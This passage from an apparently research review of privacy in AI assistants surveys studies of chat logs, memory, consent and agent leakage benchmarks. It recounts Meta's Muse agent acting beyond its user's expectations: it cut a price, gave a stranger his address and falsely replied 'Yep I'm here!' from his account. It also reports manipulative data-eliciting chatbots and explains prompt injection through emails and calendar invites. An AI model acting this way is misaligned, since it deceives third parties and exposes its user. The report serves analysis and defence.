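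None of this identifies an individual. Millions of people are Brazilian women aged 25 to 34, and the experiment did not include any attempt to find donors' names. The experiment is good evidence that removing explicit statements does not remove all personal information. It also shows a second kind of harm, in which a company acts on a wrong guess. For example, this model would misclassify an older woman who works in software as a young man.

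*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used invented conversations instead of real ones. The researchers took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had one AI model play each person and talk to another model about that person's troubles. A separate model then tried to recover 21 facts from the conversation, such as the person's occupation or whether they had received counselling. It could recover 33% to 41% of each profile, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time.

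The simulated users had instructions to treat personal information as private by default, yet 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. Wang and colleagues could check every inference against a known profile, more thoroughly than any study of donated logs could, without exposing a real patient. They also found about as much disclosure in these conversations as in real counselling transcripts. But a model playing a distressed person may give away its profile in ways a real person would not, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how much real users reveal.

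### What ChatGPT saved without a request

Two of the donor collections also show what ChatGPT saved about its users. Its older memory system stored short statements about the user, and the exported histories recorded each one with the message that led to it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of these memories from 80 of the donors in Karnam and colleagues' collection, 15 of whom had none.

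In 96% of cases, the user's message contained no detectable request to save anything. Zaman and Hoque found almost the same share, 95.36%, among 7,051 memories from 766 of their donors. Both teams searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests worded differently, such as "from now on, assume I'm vegetarian". Only a large number of missed requests would change the conclusion.

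OpenAI told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, and users may want some of these details saved. A person who mentions a nut allergy, for example, may be glad not to have to repeat it. The evidence is less favourable to OpenAI on sensitive information, which the company says it trains ChatGPT not to save unasked.

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the memories and found personal data in 28% of them. About 7% contained data in the GDPR's special categories, which include health, religion and sexual orientation, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. One entry, in Italian, recorded that the user had rheumatoid arthritis. The study does not report how many of the special-category memories users had requested. But 7% of the 2,050 memories is about 144, and users had requested only 84 memories of any kind. If the labels are right, ChatGPT must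 have saved at least about 60 sensitive memories without being asked.

More than half of the memories also described the user's state of mind, most often a wish or goal. For instance, ChatGPT recorded that one user wanted to make meaningful changes in his life and that another sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. Such details might not legally count as sensitive, but many people would mind a relative reading them.

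Most memories were faithful to what the user had written. GPT-4o classified 77% as restating or paraphrasing it, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having weak support or none. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. That inference is harmless and probably right, but it would matter much more if ChatGPT saved that a user had a medical condition because they had asked about it.

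Zaman and Hoque report health information in 41% of memories, a figure that needs more caution. Most of this information was again age, gender or occupation. The same model also gave 82% of all memories its lowest risk score, which it was instructed to use only for text with no personal health data, so by that measure only 18% of memories contained any.

They also argue that memory turns passing symptoms into permanent traits, citing examples such as an entry about a persistent cough and an evening fever. The concern is reasonable, since a memory can outlast an illness. But their totals do not show that memory concentrates the most sensitive material. High-risk entries made up 3.63% of memories, almost exactly their share of conversations, and symptoms were a smaller part of the health data in memory than in the chats.

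This kind of research may no longer be possible to repeat. According to Zaman and Hoque, by September 2026 OpenAI had by default replaced the list of separate memories with a summary, and the export no longer appeared to include the separate entries. Users can switch back to the older system, but newer memories come from a background process that combines many conversations, and outsiders have no comparable record of what it keeps or why.

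### How reliable the numbers are

All the large counts depend on labels from AI models, because a million messages are too many to label by hand. Karnam and colleagues checked their labels against human judgements on 50 conversations containing 262 turns. GPT-4o's labels for personal data were right 79% of the time.

The 79% accuracy supports the 22% figure less than it seems to. If 22% of turns really contain personal data, a program that labelled every turn "none" would be right 78% of the time, though this comparison is rough because the 79% may also require the model to name the right type of data. With about a fifth of the labels wrong, the 22% could be well off. The true share would be about 1% if every error were a false alarm and about 43% if every error were an omission. Neither extreme is likely, because errors in both directions probably cancel out to some extent, but the figure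 can't be relied on to the nearest percentage point.

Dash and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Two people labelling the same memories agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time. Some of the disagreement is due to the subject more than the model, since people also disagree about what is personal.

Definitions account for much of the variation between studies. The GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person, which is appropriate for a law but includes a lot of trivial material. In Zaman and Garimella's collection, a remark about blocking advertisements in a web browser counts as a disclosure about lifestyle. Their criteria are also hard to follow, because the filter's written instructions cover only self-descriptions such as age, gender and religion, yet the messages it flagged are mostly about work, habits and moods. It would be a serious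 mistake to read "34.5% of messages contain personal information" as meaning that a third of messages contain secrets.

The donors are not typical either, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the results. People who share their chat history for $5 probably worry less about privacy than most and may type more freely, but anyone with something very sensitive in their history had good reason not to take part. Karnam and colleagues' donors were heavy users, 61% of them men and only 1.3% aged 65 or over. Zaman and Garimella's were younger, more fluent in English and more comfortable with technology than the populations of their countries. None of the studies reports how many donors had children.

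Despite these weaknesses, two teams working with different donors, models and countries both found that people routinely share personal information when using ChatGPT. That broad finding is much more reliable than any of the percentages.

### What these logs leave out

The donated histories provide very little evidence about assistants with access to calendars and inboxes, partly because the last donations came in months before Muse and dots appeared. In addition, both Karnam and colleagues and Zaman and Garimella gave the labelling model only the users' messages, to avoid counting ChatGPT's own words as disclosures. If a donor had connected a calendar and asked what was on that week, the researchers would count the request but not the appointments ChatGPT found.

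The percentages cannot be applied directly to connected accounts, where other people write most of the text. The average donor in Karnam and colleagues' study sent about 2,750 messages over roughly two years, and about 600 of them contained personal data. An assistant connected to the inbox of Fambot's founder, who gets 20 to 40 emails a day about his children, would receive 600 emails about them in 15 to 30 days.

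A study of connected accounts would also be harder to run. People who donate their chat histories give researchers mostly their own words, and can reasonably consent to that. To study an inbox, researchers would have to ask hundreds of correspondents for permission or expose the non-users whose privacy they wanted to study.

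## Why people reveal more than they realise

A chat log records what a person typed, but not whether they meant to reveal it. They may not have noticed that a pasted document contained personal information. They may be wrong about who receives the information or how long it is kept, or may not realise what it reveals when combined with other details. Most evidence on these mistakes comes from small studies of chatbots, not of assistants connected to people's accounts.

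### Not noticing that anything was disclosed

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo watched ten computer science students think aloud while using a copy of ChatGPT. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about privacy. The students summarised and sorted emails, drafted messages, and searched long documents, such as a housing contract, for a single detail. The material contained names, home addresses, social security numbers and bank details, and the instructions implied that students should treat it as real.

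In the first session, eight of the ten participants showed no sign of thinking about privacy and pasted in most of the sensitive material. Another at first left out some of the "from" and "to" lines in emails, but stopped by the later tasks. The tenth hardly used the chatbot. Nobody opened the settings for training use and memory, although they were in the same place as in ChatGPT.

In the second session, a panel appeared when a student pressed send. It highlighted names, addresses, dates of birth and similar details, and offered to remove them, replace them with fake ones or make them less specific. Of the nine students who tried to send such details, three anonymised everything the panel had flagged, five anonymised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. Four also began removing details by hand, and five changed at least one privacy setting. The researchers had designed the panel to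 ignore health and financial information, and only one student looked for anything it had missed. Four others noticed missed details, such as a bank account number, or realised there might be some, but did nothing.

When the students did think about privacy, they mostly asked whether the chatbot needed the detail for the task. They also considered how sensitive it was, whether it was already public and how much effort it would take to remove. One admitted to being more careful with their own phone number than with someone else's, and said this "is not good".

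Ten students at one university can't show how common this is, and they may have been careless because the people in the documents were invented. They all used the panel in their second session, so practice may explain part of the change. Even so, they were training to build software, and most of them thought about privacy only when something interrupted them, which rarely happens with a connected inbox.

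### Who people think receives it

In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people in the United States to work through a hotel booking with two chatbots and then draw where their information went. With ChatGPT, which used an add-on from the travel company Expedia, every participant drew the information going from themselves to the chatbot and on to Expedia, and none included OpenAI. With Google's Gemini, nine left out the parent company, while the other twelve split evenly between three ideas of Google's role. Participants trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more, apparently because they pictured fewer companies in it.

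A drawing may leave out something the person knows. If the researchers had asked directly whether OpenAI could see the booking, many participants would probably have said yes. The drawings are better evidence of what people have in mind while using a chatbot, which may matter more than what they know when they decide what to type.

For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, published in September 2026, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Six found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, because the assistant needed the information to help them and would not judge them. One contrasted this with taxi drivers who had cancelled after learning that the passenger was blind. Three others thought mainly about the company that stores the conversation, and told assistants less than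 they would tell a person they trusted.

The remaining three did not fit neatly into either group. One used ChatGPT without an account because they did not want it to build a picture of them and judge them. Another had written their disability into the assistant's standing instructions to avoid repeating it. When the company behind one of their assistants quickly rejected them for an internship, they wondered whether someone there had looked at their history. Nothing suggests that anyone had, but they had not been thinking about the company when they wrote the instructions.

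The grouping is the researchers' interpretation of a small sample. The six who shared freely also knew that a company was involved, but knowing this did not affect what they said about their disability.

### How long people think it lasts

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that a substantial group of its participants thought an assistant's memory lasted for only one conversation. Some opened a new chat to make it forget. That used to work with chatbots in general, so the belief is probably outdated rather than careless, but people who hold it will speak more freely. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants did not know that assistants keep memories until the interview.

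Product wording may add to the confusion. Zaman and Hoque quote the line "you can teach ChatGPT something new by simply saying it" from OpenAI's help page on memory, as it read around February 2026. A reader could easily take this to mean that ChatGPT saves a memory only when asked, but it had saved almost all the memories in Zaman and Hoque's collection without a request.

People also find it hard to predict where a stored fact will turn up. One of the disabled participants had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning. The assistant then ended every reminder to drink water with advice to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. Another participant, who did research for clients, found that the assistant had recorded them as working for the clients' organisations. Seven of the 12 still welcomed memory because it spared them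 from explaining their disability repeatedly.

### What separate details reveal together

Some of the students Nezhad and colleagues observed did think about how personal details combine. One said that a phone number and a date of birth were riskier together than apart, and concluded that sharing only one of them was safe. Another copied an insurance document starting just below his name and said that leaving the name out should be enough.

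Both were sensible about a single message. But an assistant with memory can combine a date of birth shared today with a phone number shared last month, and an account normally has a name on it from the start. Removing the name also leaves a good deal of other personal information in place, as the experiment on redacted chat histories showed.

Requests for help can reveal things that the user never states. Half of the participants in the disability interviews first described giving the assistant an instruction rather than a diagnosis, such as asking it to leave out asterisks because they use a screen reader. One blind participant did not recall telling ChatGPT that they were blind and thought it had inferred this from the documents they uploaded. These accounts show that some people notice such inferences afterwards, but not how many people expect them. This is the least studied of the four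 mistakes.

### Permission screens and training settings

People seem to understand permission screens better than critics often assume. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) showed 100 people in the United States requests from Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability for access to Google accounts. Depending on the app, 91% to 97% understood that the usual request would give the app full access to the data concerned. More than 40% said they would be unlikely to agree. When Zoom's request was limited to what it needed, the share unlikely to agree fell from 42.5% to 12%.

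The survey did not involve AI assistants, and nobody in it was actually trying to join a meeting. It also asked people what the permission meant before asking whether they would grant it, so they had to pay attention. The result is still good evidence that people can read these permission screens.

*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 293 parents of young children read the privacy policy of a children's learning app and answered six questions about it. Parents who saw the policy as plain text spent a median of 10 seconds reading it, and 17.4% of them passed the quiz by getting at least five answers right. The design with the highest pass rate on the first attempt added illustrated slides that repeated the main terms, and 41.7% of the parents who saw it passed. Some groups could take the quiz twice, but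 only about a third of all parents ever passed, although 85.4% said they understood the terms.

The two results are compatible. A permission screen briefly states what an app can read, and most people can follow it. The terms on training, retention and staff access are in documents that people skim for a few seconds. A parent may therefore understand that an assistant can read their inbox but know very little about what the company may do with their emails.

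Training settings are even harder to understand. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 US adults who use chatbots for emotional support. Each participant rated four of nine common privacy controls, and the training opt-out was rated the least protective. Some did not know whether training would affect only their own chatbot or everyone's. Of those who rated the opt-out, 14% had used one in their own emotional conversations, while 46% of those who rated deleting a conversation had deleted one.

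Kwesi and colleagues' study suggests that people value being able to delete a chatbot conversation more than they value the opt-out. The researchers say the opt-out made people less willing to use a chatbot, but their model compares it with deletion, not with having no control. Some participants also said the opt-out had alerted them to a use of their data that they had not considered.

Even people who want to opt out of training may struggle to. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) collects complaints that the setting is hard to find. One user pointed out that OpenAI had changed its label from "chat history and model training" to "improve the model for everyone", which left guides out of date. The new label also makes turning the setting off sound a little selfish. One of the ten students said they would opt out, but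 left the setting on after reading ChatGPT's description of it.

### How design draws information out

The best experimental evidence comes from Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three open models with one of four sets of hidden instructions. Participants could talk about anything and learned the study's real purpose only afterwards.

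| Chatbot | Hidden instructions | Personal information collected | Participants' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chat normally | Least | Trusted; little false information |
| Direct | Ask for personal information at every turn | Most | Seen as risky; more false information |
| User-benefit | Answer the request, then ask | About as much as the direct version | Seen as risky; more false information |
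| Reciprocal | Answer, sympathise, tell a story about someone with a similar experience, promise confidentiality, then ask | More than benign, less than the other two | Trusted as much as the benign version; little false information |

All three chatbots that asked for personal information got significantly more of it than the benign one. The paper's abstract calls the social (reciprocal) approach the most effective, which is true only if effectiveness includes trust as well as the quantity of information. Blunt questions produced more answers, but one person felt "like I was being interrogated", and many gave false or vague details. The researchers checked a sample of these claims against participants' recruitment records. Of 40 people confirmed to have given false details, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbot and only four to the reciprocal one.

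Follow-up questions worked best when they seemed relevant to the conversation. One participant who wanted advice on changing jobs expected questions about their skills and was annoyed when the chatbot asked for their name and age. Participants did not make this complaint about the reciprocal version, whose questions stayed close to what they had just said. A family assistant has many chances to ask such questions. If a parent asks for a packing list for a school trip, "Does she take any medicine?" is a helpful question, and the answer is health information about a child.

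Zhan and colleagues also tried an ordinary form, offering a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Only 24% of people gave any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to the three chatbots that asked for them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people filled in the form before they had received any help, while a single answer in a long conversation was enough to count. Still, it suggests that a set-up interview will collect more than a sign-up page with the same questions. Family products already ask for children's names, ages and schools during set-up, when the parent has a clear reason to answer and has not yet seen what the product can do without those details.

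The techniques that made the reciprocal chatbot effective, such as sympathy and relevant questions, also make an assistant pleasant to use, so a company could obtain some of the same effect without intending it. The experiment doesn't show that any company instructs its assistant to extract information. It used models from 2024, and the most common disclosures were age, hobbies and country.

Permission requests also lead people to reveal more, by grouping information they want to share with information they do not. Li and colleagues examined 62 apps on Google's marketplace for work software and judged that 50 requested more access than their described functions needed. In many cases, Google offered developers no narrower option.

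*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends partly on trust, time and fatigue. If an agent asks for approval before every step, the user will eventually be tired when answering. Accepting a connector may also mean never having to think about it again, whereas the request may return the next day if the user refuses.

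### Do people knowingly trade privacy for help?

A simpler explanation for all of this could be that people know roughly what they are giving up and think the help is worth it. Some of the evidence supports this. One of the disabled participants had considered the company behind the assistant and said, "I've thought about it, but I don't really care." *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises an earlier survey about chatbots in group chats on services such as WhatsApp and Slack. Many people underestimated what the bots could read, but even those who were well aware usually kept using them because they were useful.

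The consent experiment also supports this. In the groups where parents could agree to the policy whether or not they passed the quiz, 97.3% of those who failed and 96.9% of those who passed agreed, so understanding the terms made practically no difference. However, only 32 parents in these groups passed, and the request was an imaginary one for a simple learning app, so refusing would have protected nothing.

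People also refuse to give assistants access when the benefit doesn't justify the privacy risk. In *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group*, Madan, Bindu and colleagues (2026) describe a blind professor who was "very tempted" to connect Gemini to his Google account because he has so much information to sift through. He held back because he thought he could only share everything or nothing, and his email contained data about students. He is one person in a five-member research group, but few other sources describe someone deciding whether to connect an assistant to their accounts.

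Other findings are hard to explain as a knowing trade. A person who believes that a new chat wipes the assistant's memory has not agreed to permanent storage. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, people trusted the reciprocal chatbot as much as the benign one even though they had told it much more, so their sense of safety did not reflect how much they had disclosed. The students' change of behaviour is more ambiguous. Some had plainly not thought about privacy before the panel appeared, but effort also mattered to one student, who said he would not normally bother to anonymise anything and did so only because it now took one click.

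A user can also accept a trade without thinking it fair. The people who rejected Zoom's broad request but would have accepted a narrow one wanted the service while giving up less privacy. When an app offers only the broad version, accepting it shows that the person prefers it to nothing. In the disability interviews, a participant who disclosed very little said they could be careful because they had a sighted spouse and a paid service that describes images. Someone without those alternatives might disclose more, even with the same knowledge.

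Other people are resigned to the risk. About one in six of the people Kwesi and colleagues surveyed thought that no control would really protect them, and one called protection "just a word, not a guarantee". These people know about the risk, but it would be odd to say they had chosen to trade their privacy for a benefit.

People probably make many deliberate disclosures because they knowingly trade privacy for a benefit, as when they describe a symptom to get advice about it. This trade probably explains much less of what they reveal after connecting an account. It can't explain the exposure of people who don't use the assistant but whose information is in a user's inbox, because they haven't agreed to any trade.

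### What surveys of concern can show

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users, most of whom used it at least weekly. About 64% said they had privacy concerns about their conversations. Researchers call this gap between concern and behaviour the privacy paradox. Some people cite it as evidence that users do not mean what they say, and others as evidence that something prevents users from acting on their concerns.

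A survey like this can show that people are not indifferent to privacy, but not which of the two explanations is right, because agreeing that privacy is a concern is easy and doesn't require knowing what the company does. Continued use is equally ambiguous, since a worried person may keep using ChatGPT but leave out their medical history. Kwesi and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between people's privacy intentions and their behaviour online. They suggest that answers predict behaviour better when the questions are specific.

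Specific survey questions can show what people are concerned about. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% of respondents said they would rather have an AI tool than a person read them a sensitive document, provided the tool did not save or share the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents still preferred the tool if the images went to a technology company. The survey does not show how many of them check where the images go before photographing a sensitive document.

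## How assistants pass personal information to the wrong people

In September 2026, Meta's agent Muse gave a stranger the home address of Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto who was selling a computer keyboard. Muse was doing a job Robb had given it, on an account he had let it use. The incident is unusually well documented because Robb posted screenshots of Muse's explanation and Meta replied to him publicly.

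### The keyboard sale

Robb regularly reviews consumer technology and, as Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, went into the experiment "like a guinea pig". The sequence below combines an Associated Press article published by KSL with two earlier reports, Constantin's *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (2026) and Europa Press' *La IA Muse de Meta dio la dirección de un usuario* (2026):

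1. Robb let Muse use his profile on Facebook Marketplace, where people sell second-hand goods, and gave it "always allow" permission.
2. He supplied a template for replies to buyers, which included the address where they could collect items.
3. Muse agreed to sell the keyboard for less than the asking price without consulting Robb. When the buyer asked for the address, Muse gave it.
4. The buyer reached the building at about 9.15 in the evening and sent several messages. At 9.27, Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb did not know that anyone was coming.
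5. The buyer left at 9.38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologised to the buyer from Robb's account, offered to try again another day, and told Robb late that night what it had done.

The times come from Muse's own message to Robb. Meta has not published a log.

In Meta's first response, David Singleton of the Muse team wrote that the company had investigated similar reports and consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and "correctly asked for permission". His reply also showed that other users had made similar complaints in the three weeks since the launch. Robb answered that Muse had asked him nothing until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the screenshots could not show at that point whether Muse had overstepped its permissions.

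Robb later said he had learned that the disclosure resulted from the "always allow" permission. This makes the two accounts easier to reconcile, since Muse may have requested that permission once, at the start, and not needed his approval again. Robb had thought it would still need his approval before accepting an offer or giving out his address.

The permission explains only part of what went wrong, because it gave Muse no reason to tell the buyer that Robb was there. For another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged as an error.

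People who sell things from home often give buyers their address, usually after agreeing when to meet. Under contextual integrity, the recipient and the type of information were normal for a sale, but the condition of transmission was missing because the seller had not agreed to the visit. A filter that recognised addresses as sensitive would not have been enough, because Muse had to check whether Robb was expecting anyone.

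The case shows that an agent can disclose something serious within a permission that its user misunderstood, but not how often this happens. Robb was testing a new product and had an audience for the result, whereas someone whose sale went smoothly had little reason to post about it. TechCentral's *Meta’s new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta staff had warned before the launch that the agent got around guardrails and exposed users' photos. Those warnings make it less likely that Robb's case was highly unusual, but they don't show how common such disclosures are either.

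### Too much detail, or the wrong setting

An agent can also reveal more than a routine message requires. In the oncology appointment example, the manager only needed to know that the woman was busy, but the agent also gave the reason.

An assistant that remembers past conversations can reveal a fact in a setting where it doesn't belong. Joanna, the mother in the invented family, might ask the assistant for advice about leaving her job. If she asks it a week later to write to her manager about swapping a shift, the draft might mention that she is reconsidering her hours. That detail would come from the earlier conversation, since nothing in her request or her calendar suggests it.

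A message may reveal personal information without stating it. If an assistant asks a hotel for a fridge to keep medicine cold, the hotel learns something about a guest's health, but it needs to know. If the assistant includes the same request in a note to the other families on the trip, they learn just as much and have no use for it. *InferPriv* (2026) tests models on this distinction. It gives a model the memories of ten invented people, with 27 statements for each, and routine messages to write. Judges marked which of a person's needs each message had to accommodate, and agreed unanimously on 94.5% of 660 combinations.

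### Shared devices and public links

An assistant can reveal personal information to the wrong person even when what it writes is suitable for its user. People who share an account can read each other's conversations, and they may learn more if the assistant is connected to other accounts, such as email. If Ella borrows Joanna's tablet for homework and asks what is happening this week, the assistant may answer from Joanna's inbox. An assistant that sends reminders unprompted may display them on a kitchen screen in front of a visitor.

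Shared calendars have a similar weakness. Joanna might ask her agent to book a meeting with a solicitor about Ella's living arrangements. If the agent saves the entry in the calendar she shares with Ella's father, he will see it at once, even though the agent hasn't messaged anyone.

Some people publish their chatbot conversations by mistake. Many chatbots let users share a chat as a web page. Anyone with the address can open the page, and search engines may list it. In June 2025, journalists found medical, legal and family questions in the public feed of Meta's AI app, some from people who seemed not to realise they had posted them. That summer, ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google results after users ticked a box that made shared chats discoverable. OpenAI soon withdrew the option. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok.

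The Grok figure counts shared pages, and some users no doubt meant to publish theirs. Others probably only wanted to show a friend a recipe. These cases also date from before connected accounts became common. When an assistant can read an inbox, a chat that starts with a meal plan may also contain a summary of the family's week. A parent who shares that chat to pass on the recipes also shares the summary.

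### Text written to mislead the assistant

The failures described so far can happen without anyone meaning harm, but an assistant may also read text that someone wrote to misdirect it, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and it can mistake words in the email for instructions from its user. Connecting an inbox therefore lets anyone who knows the email address put text in front of the assistant. Calendar invitations have the same effect if they appear in the calendar before the user accepts them.

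In August 2025, the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that text in a calendar invitation could misdirect Google's Gemini assistant. Google said it had strengthened its defences in response. Demonstrations like this show that an attack is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often families are attacked.

The possible damage depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that can only read email and answer its user might give a false summary. One that can also send messages or open web pages might pass the contents of the inbox to the attacker, including what teachers and relatives have written. "Always allow" also increases this risk, because it removes the approval step at which the user might have noticed an odd message.

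### What people want an agent to share

Knowing which disclosures people would accept helps in judging which are wrong. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 169 people about 60 situations in which someone passes on private information, such as a friend's recent trauma. A language model wrote nine versions of each disclosure, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifying information. Each participant judged all nine versions for ten situations. Participants imagined themselves as the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about, and either a person or an AI agent did the sharing.

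The table shows how the extremes of the two scales apply to the invented family. In the example, Joanna is explaining to a colleague why she wants to swap a shift.

| | No identifying information | Fully identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| General | A child I know has a health problem | Ella has a health problem |
| Very detailed | A child I know has diabetes, and her blood sugar fell twice last night | Ella has diabetes, and her blood sugar fell twice last night |

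People accepted a disclosure less often as it became more detailed or easier to trace to someone. They were less tolerant of identifying information when an AI agent shared it, especially if they had a strong general need for privacy. One participant would let a friend's agent tell a mutual friend about the participant's trauma in general terms, but rejected the more detailed versions. A rule such as "never mention health" would therefore block disclosures that some people accept, and permission to discuss a subject would allow details they don't want shared.

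Participants who imagined receiving news about a third person were more willing to accept detailed messages that identified nobody if an agent had written them, so using an agent did not make people more cautious in every respect. This result came from a follow-up analysis and needs to be replicated before anyone builds a product around it.

All the situations in the experiment came from PrivacyLens, a collection of information flows that break social norms, so the results are weak evidence about routine family messages such as pick-up times. Removing names is also less useful among people who know each other. Joanna's colleague, for example, would probably guess who "a child I know" was.

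Having users approve messages before an assistant sends them does not fully solve the problem. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with a positive attitude to AI overlooked harmful disclosures in an agent's drafts, or accepted them to get a more detailed and useful message.

### How agents do in tests

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) describes one of the broadest tests of agents' disclosure decisions. In each of its 117 scenarios, the agent gets an everyday request and a set of personal apps filled with data, including a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list and a shop. In one scenario, the user asks it to send a colleague the list of office supplies, but the open shopping list also contains personal items. The agent has to include everything the recipient needs and leave out everything the scenario lists as forbidden. Mentioning even one forbidden item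 counts as a leak.

The researchers tested 15 agents. On average, the agents leaked information in 67.9% of scenarios and included all the required information in 68.8%. The table shows six of them. The last column excludes scenarios where the agent refused or evaded the task, since doing so would otherwise lower its leak rate. It is calculated by dividing the leak rate by the share of tasks the agent attempted.

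| Agent's model | Included everything required | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it attempted the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.1% | 60.7% | 6.8% | 65.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 43.6% | 62.4% | 22.2% | 80.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 78.6% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 91.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

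Goel and Gurevych used an automated search to find scenarios in which other models completed the task and also disclosed too much, and kept the ones that worked best. This almost guaranteed a high average, so the percentages don't measure the chance that an ordinary email will leak something. The researchers advise reading the scores as a ranking of the agents.

Gemini-3.1-Pro completed the most tasks but leaked personal information in 115 of the 117 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 16, but left out something necessary in 22, compared with four for Gemini. These omissions made Claude less useful, though the difference in leaks was much larger. Kimi-K2.6 did badly on both measures, so an agent that shares too much does not necessarily get more done. Simple changes, such as better instructions, reduced leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points and also made the agents more useful.

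The test appeared in June 2026, before Meta launched Muse or OpenAI launched dots, and the companies have since replaced the models it tested. The scores show how agents behaved in the first half of the year, so a parent cannot use them to choose an assistant in December.

Tests of older models are even weaker guides to how current assistants behave. *ToolMinimize*, published in August 2026, examined what agents pass to other services, such as a search engine or a map, in 20 tasks. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, included at least one unnecessary personal detail in 81.5% of its requests. An instruction to protect privacy lowered that to 36.0%, but lowered a Llama model's rate only from 81.0% to 76.2%. This kind of leak is still worth knowing about because users rarely see the text of the searches an agent makes for them.

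A more recent test, *HEAMS* (November 2026), compares six memory systems for agents on 729 tasks in which some remembered details are suitable to share and others are not. Agents using one of the systems, MilaMem, leaked something in 57.61% of tasks. The researchers then had a language model check each memory and withhold sensitive ones unless the task clearly needed them. This reduced leaks to 31.82% of tasks but made the agents somewhat less helpful.

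An agent with no memory leaked in 2.88% of the same tasks, but a judge rated only 33.88% of its answers as good. It included about a quarter of the details it could properly have shared. The comparison shows the tradeoff between privacy and usefulness, although these tests covered memory software and not a finished product such as Muse.

### When an agent shares too little

An assistant can score well on a test that counts only leaks by withholding information that people need. If it fills in a school trip form for a child with diabetes and leaves out her condition, the test records no leak, but the omission puts her in danger.

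Some researchers now measure excessive secrecy as well as leaks. *PrivacyBench* (2025) gives an assistant secrets that only some people may know and counts both errors. An instruction to respect privacy cut the average leak rate to 5.12%, but a lower leak rate is an improvement only if the assistant still tells the people who are entitled to know. In *MuPPET* (2026), a test of assistants in group conversations, an answer counts as useful if it offers helpful information about a person without revealing the private matter. For example, an assistant could tell a dinner host which dishes suit a guest without mentioning the illness behind the diet.

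*Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a way to train agents not to reveal their users' information to the other side in a negotiation. It makes an exception where law or ethics requires disclosure, such as mandatory reporting or a risk to someone else's safety. The training does not teach agents to recognise those cases, and leaves them to separate checks.

Leaks are usually harder to repair than omissions. Robb could not make the buyer forget his address, but a babysitter who needs a telephone number can usually ask for it. This is a reason for agents to withhold information when they are unsure, as long as they tell the user what they left out. However, the person missing the information doesn't always know to ask for it. For example, a trip leader who hasn't been told that Ella has diabetes would have no reason to ask where her juice is.

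## Technical ways to limit what an assistant can see and share

An assistant that withholds information when it is unsure still relies on its model to identify what is private. Other safeguards don't rely on the model for this. They restrict what the assistant can read, check what it sends, or prevent the company that runs it from reading the data.

### Narrower and shorter access

The simplest safeguard is to give the assistant less access. Muse's permissions can cover a single task, service or transaction, or last for a set period, according to Axios. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes Miniscope, a research system that works out the smallest set of permissions a task needs, then asks the user to approve them temporarily or permanently.

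Narrow access helps prevent leaks, whether the assistant makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. For example, an assistant that can see only free and busy times cannot reveal that an appointment is for oncology. An expiry date on permissions also ends access the user has forgotten about. But neither measure deletes copies the company already has or limits what the company does with data it is allowed to read.

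Both measures make the assistant less useful. If Joanna, the mother in the invented family, grants access for two weeks to plan a holiday, the assistant will miss the school's next early closing after that. She can renew the access, but she has to approve another screen each time.

### Warnings and redaction

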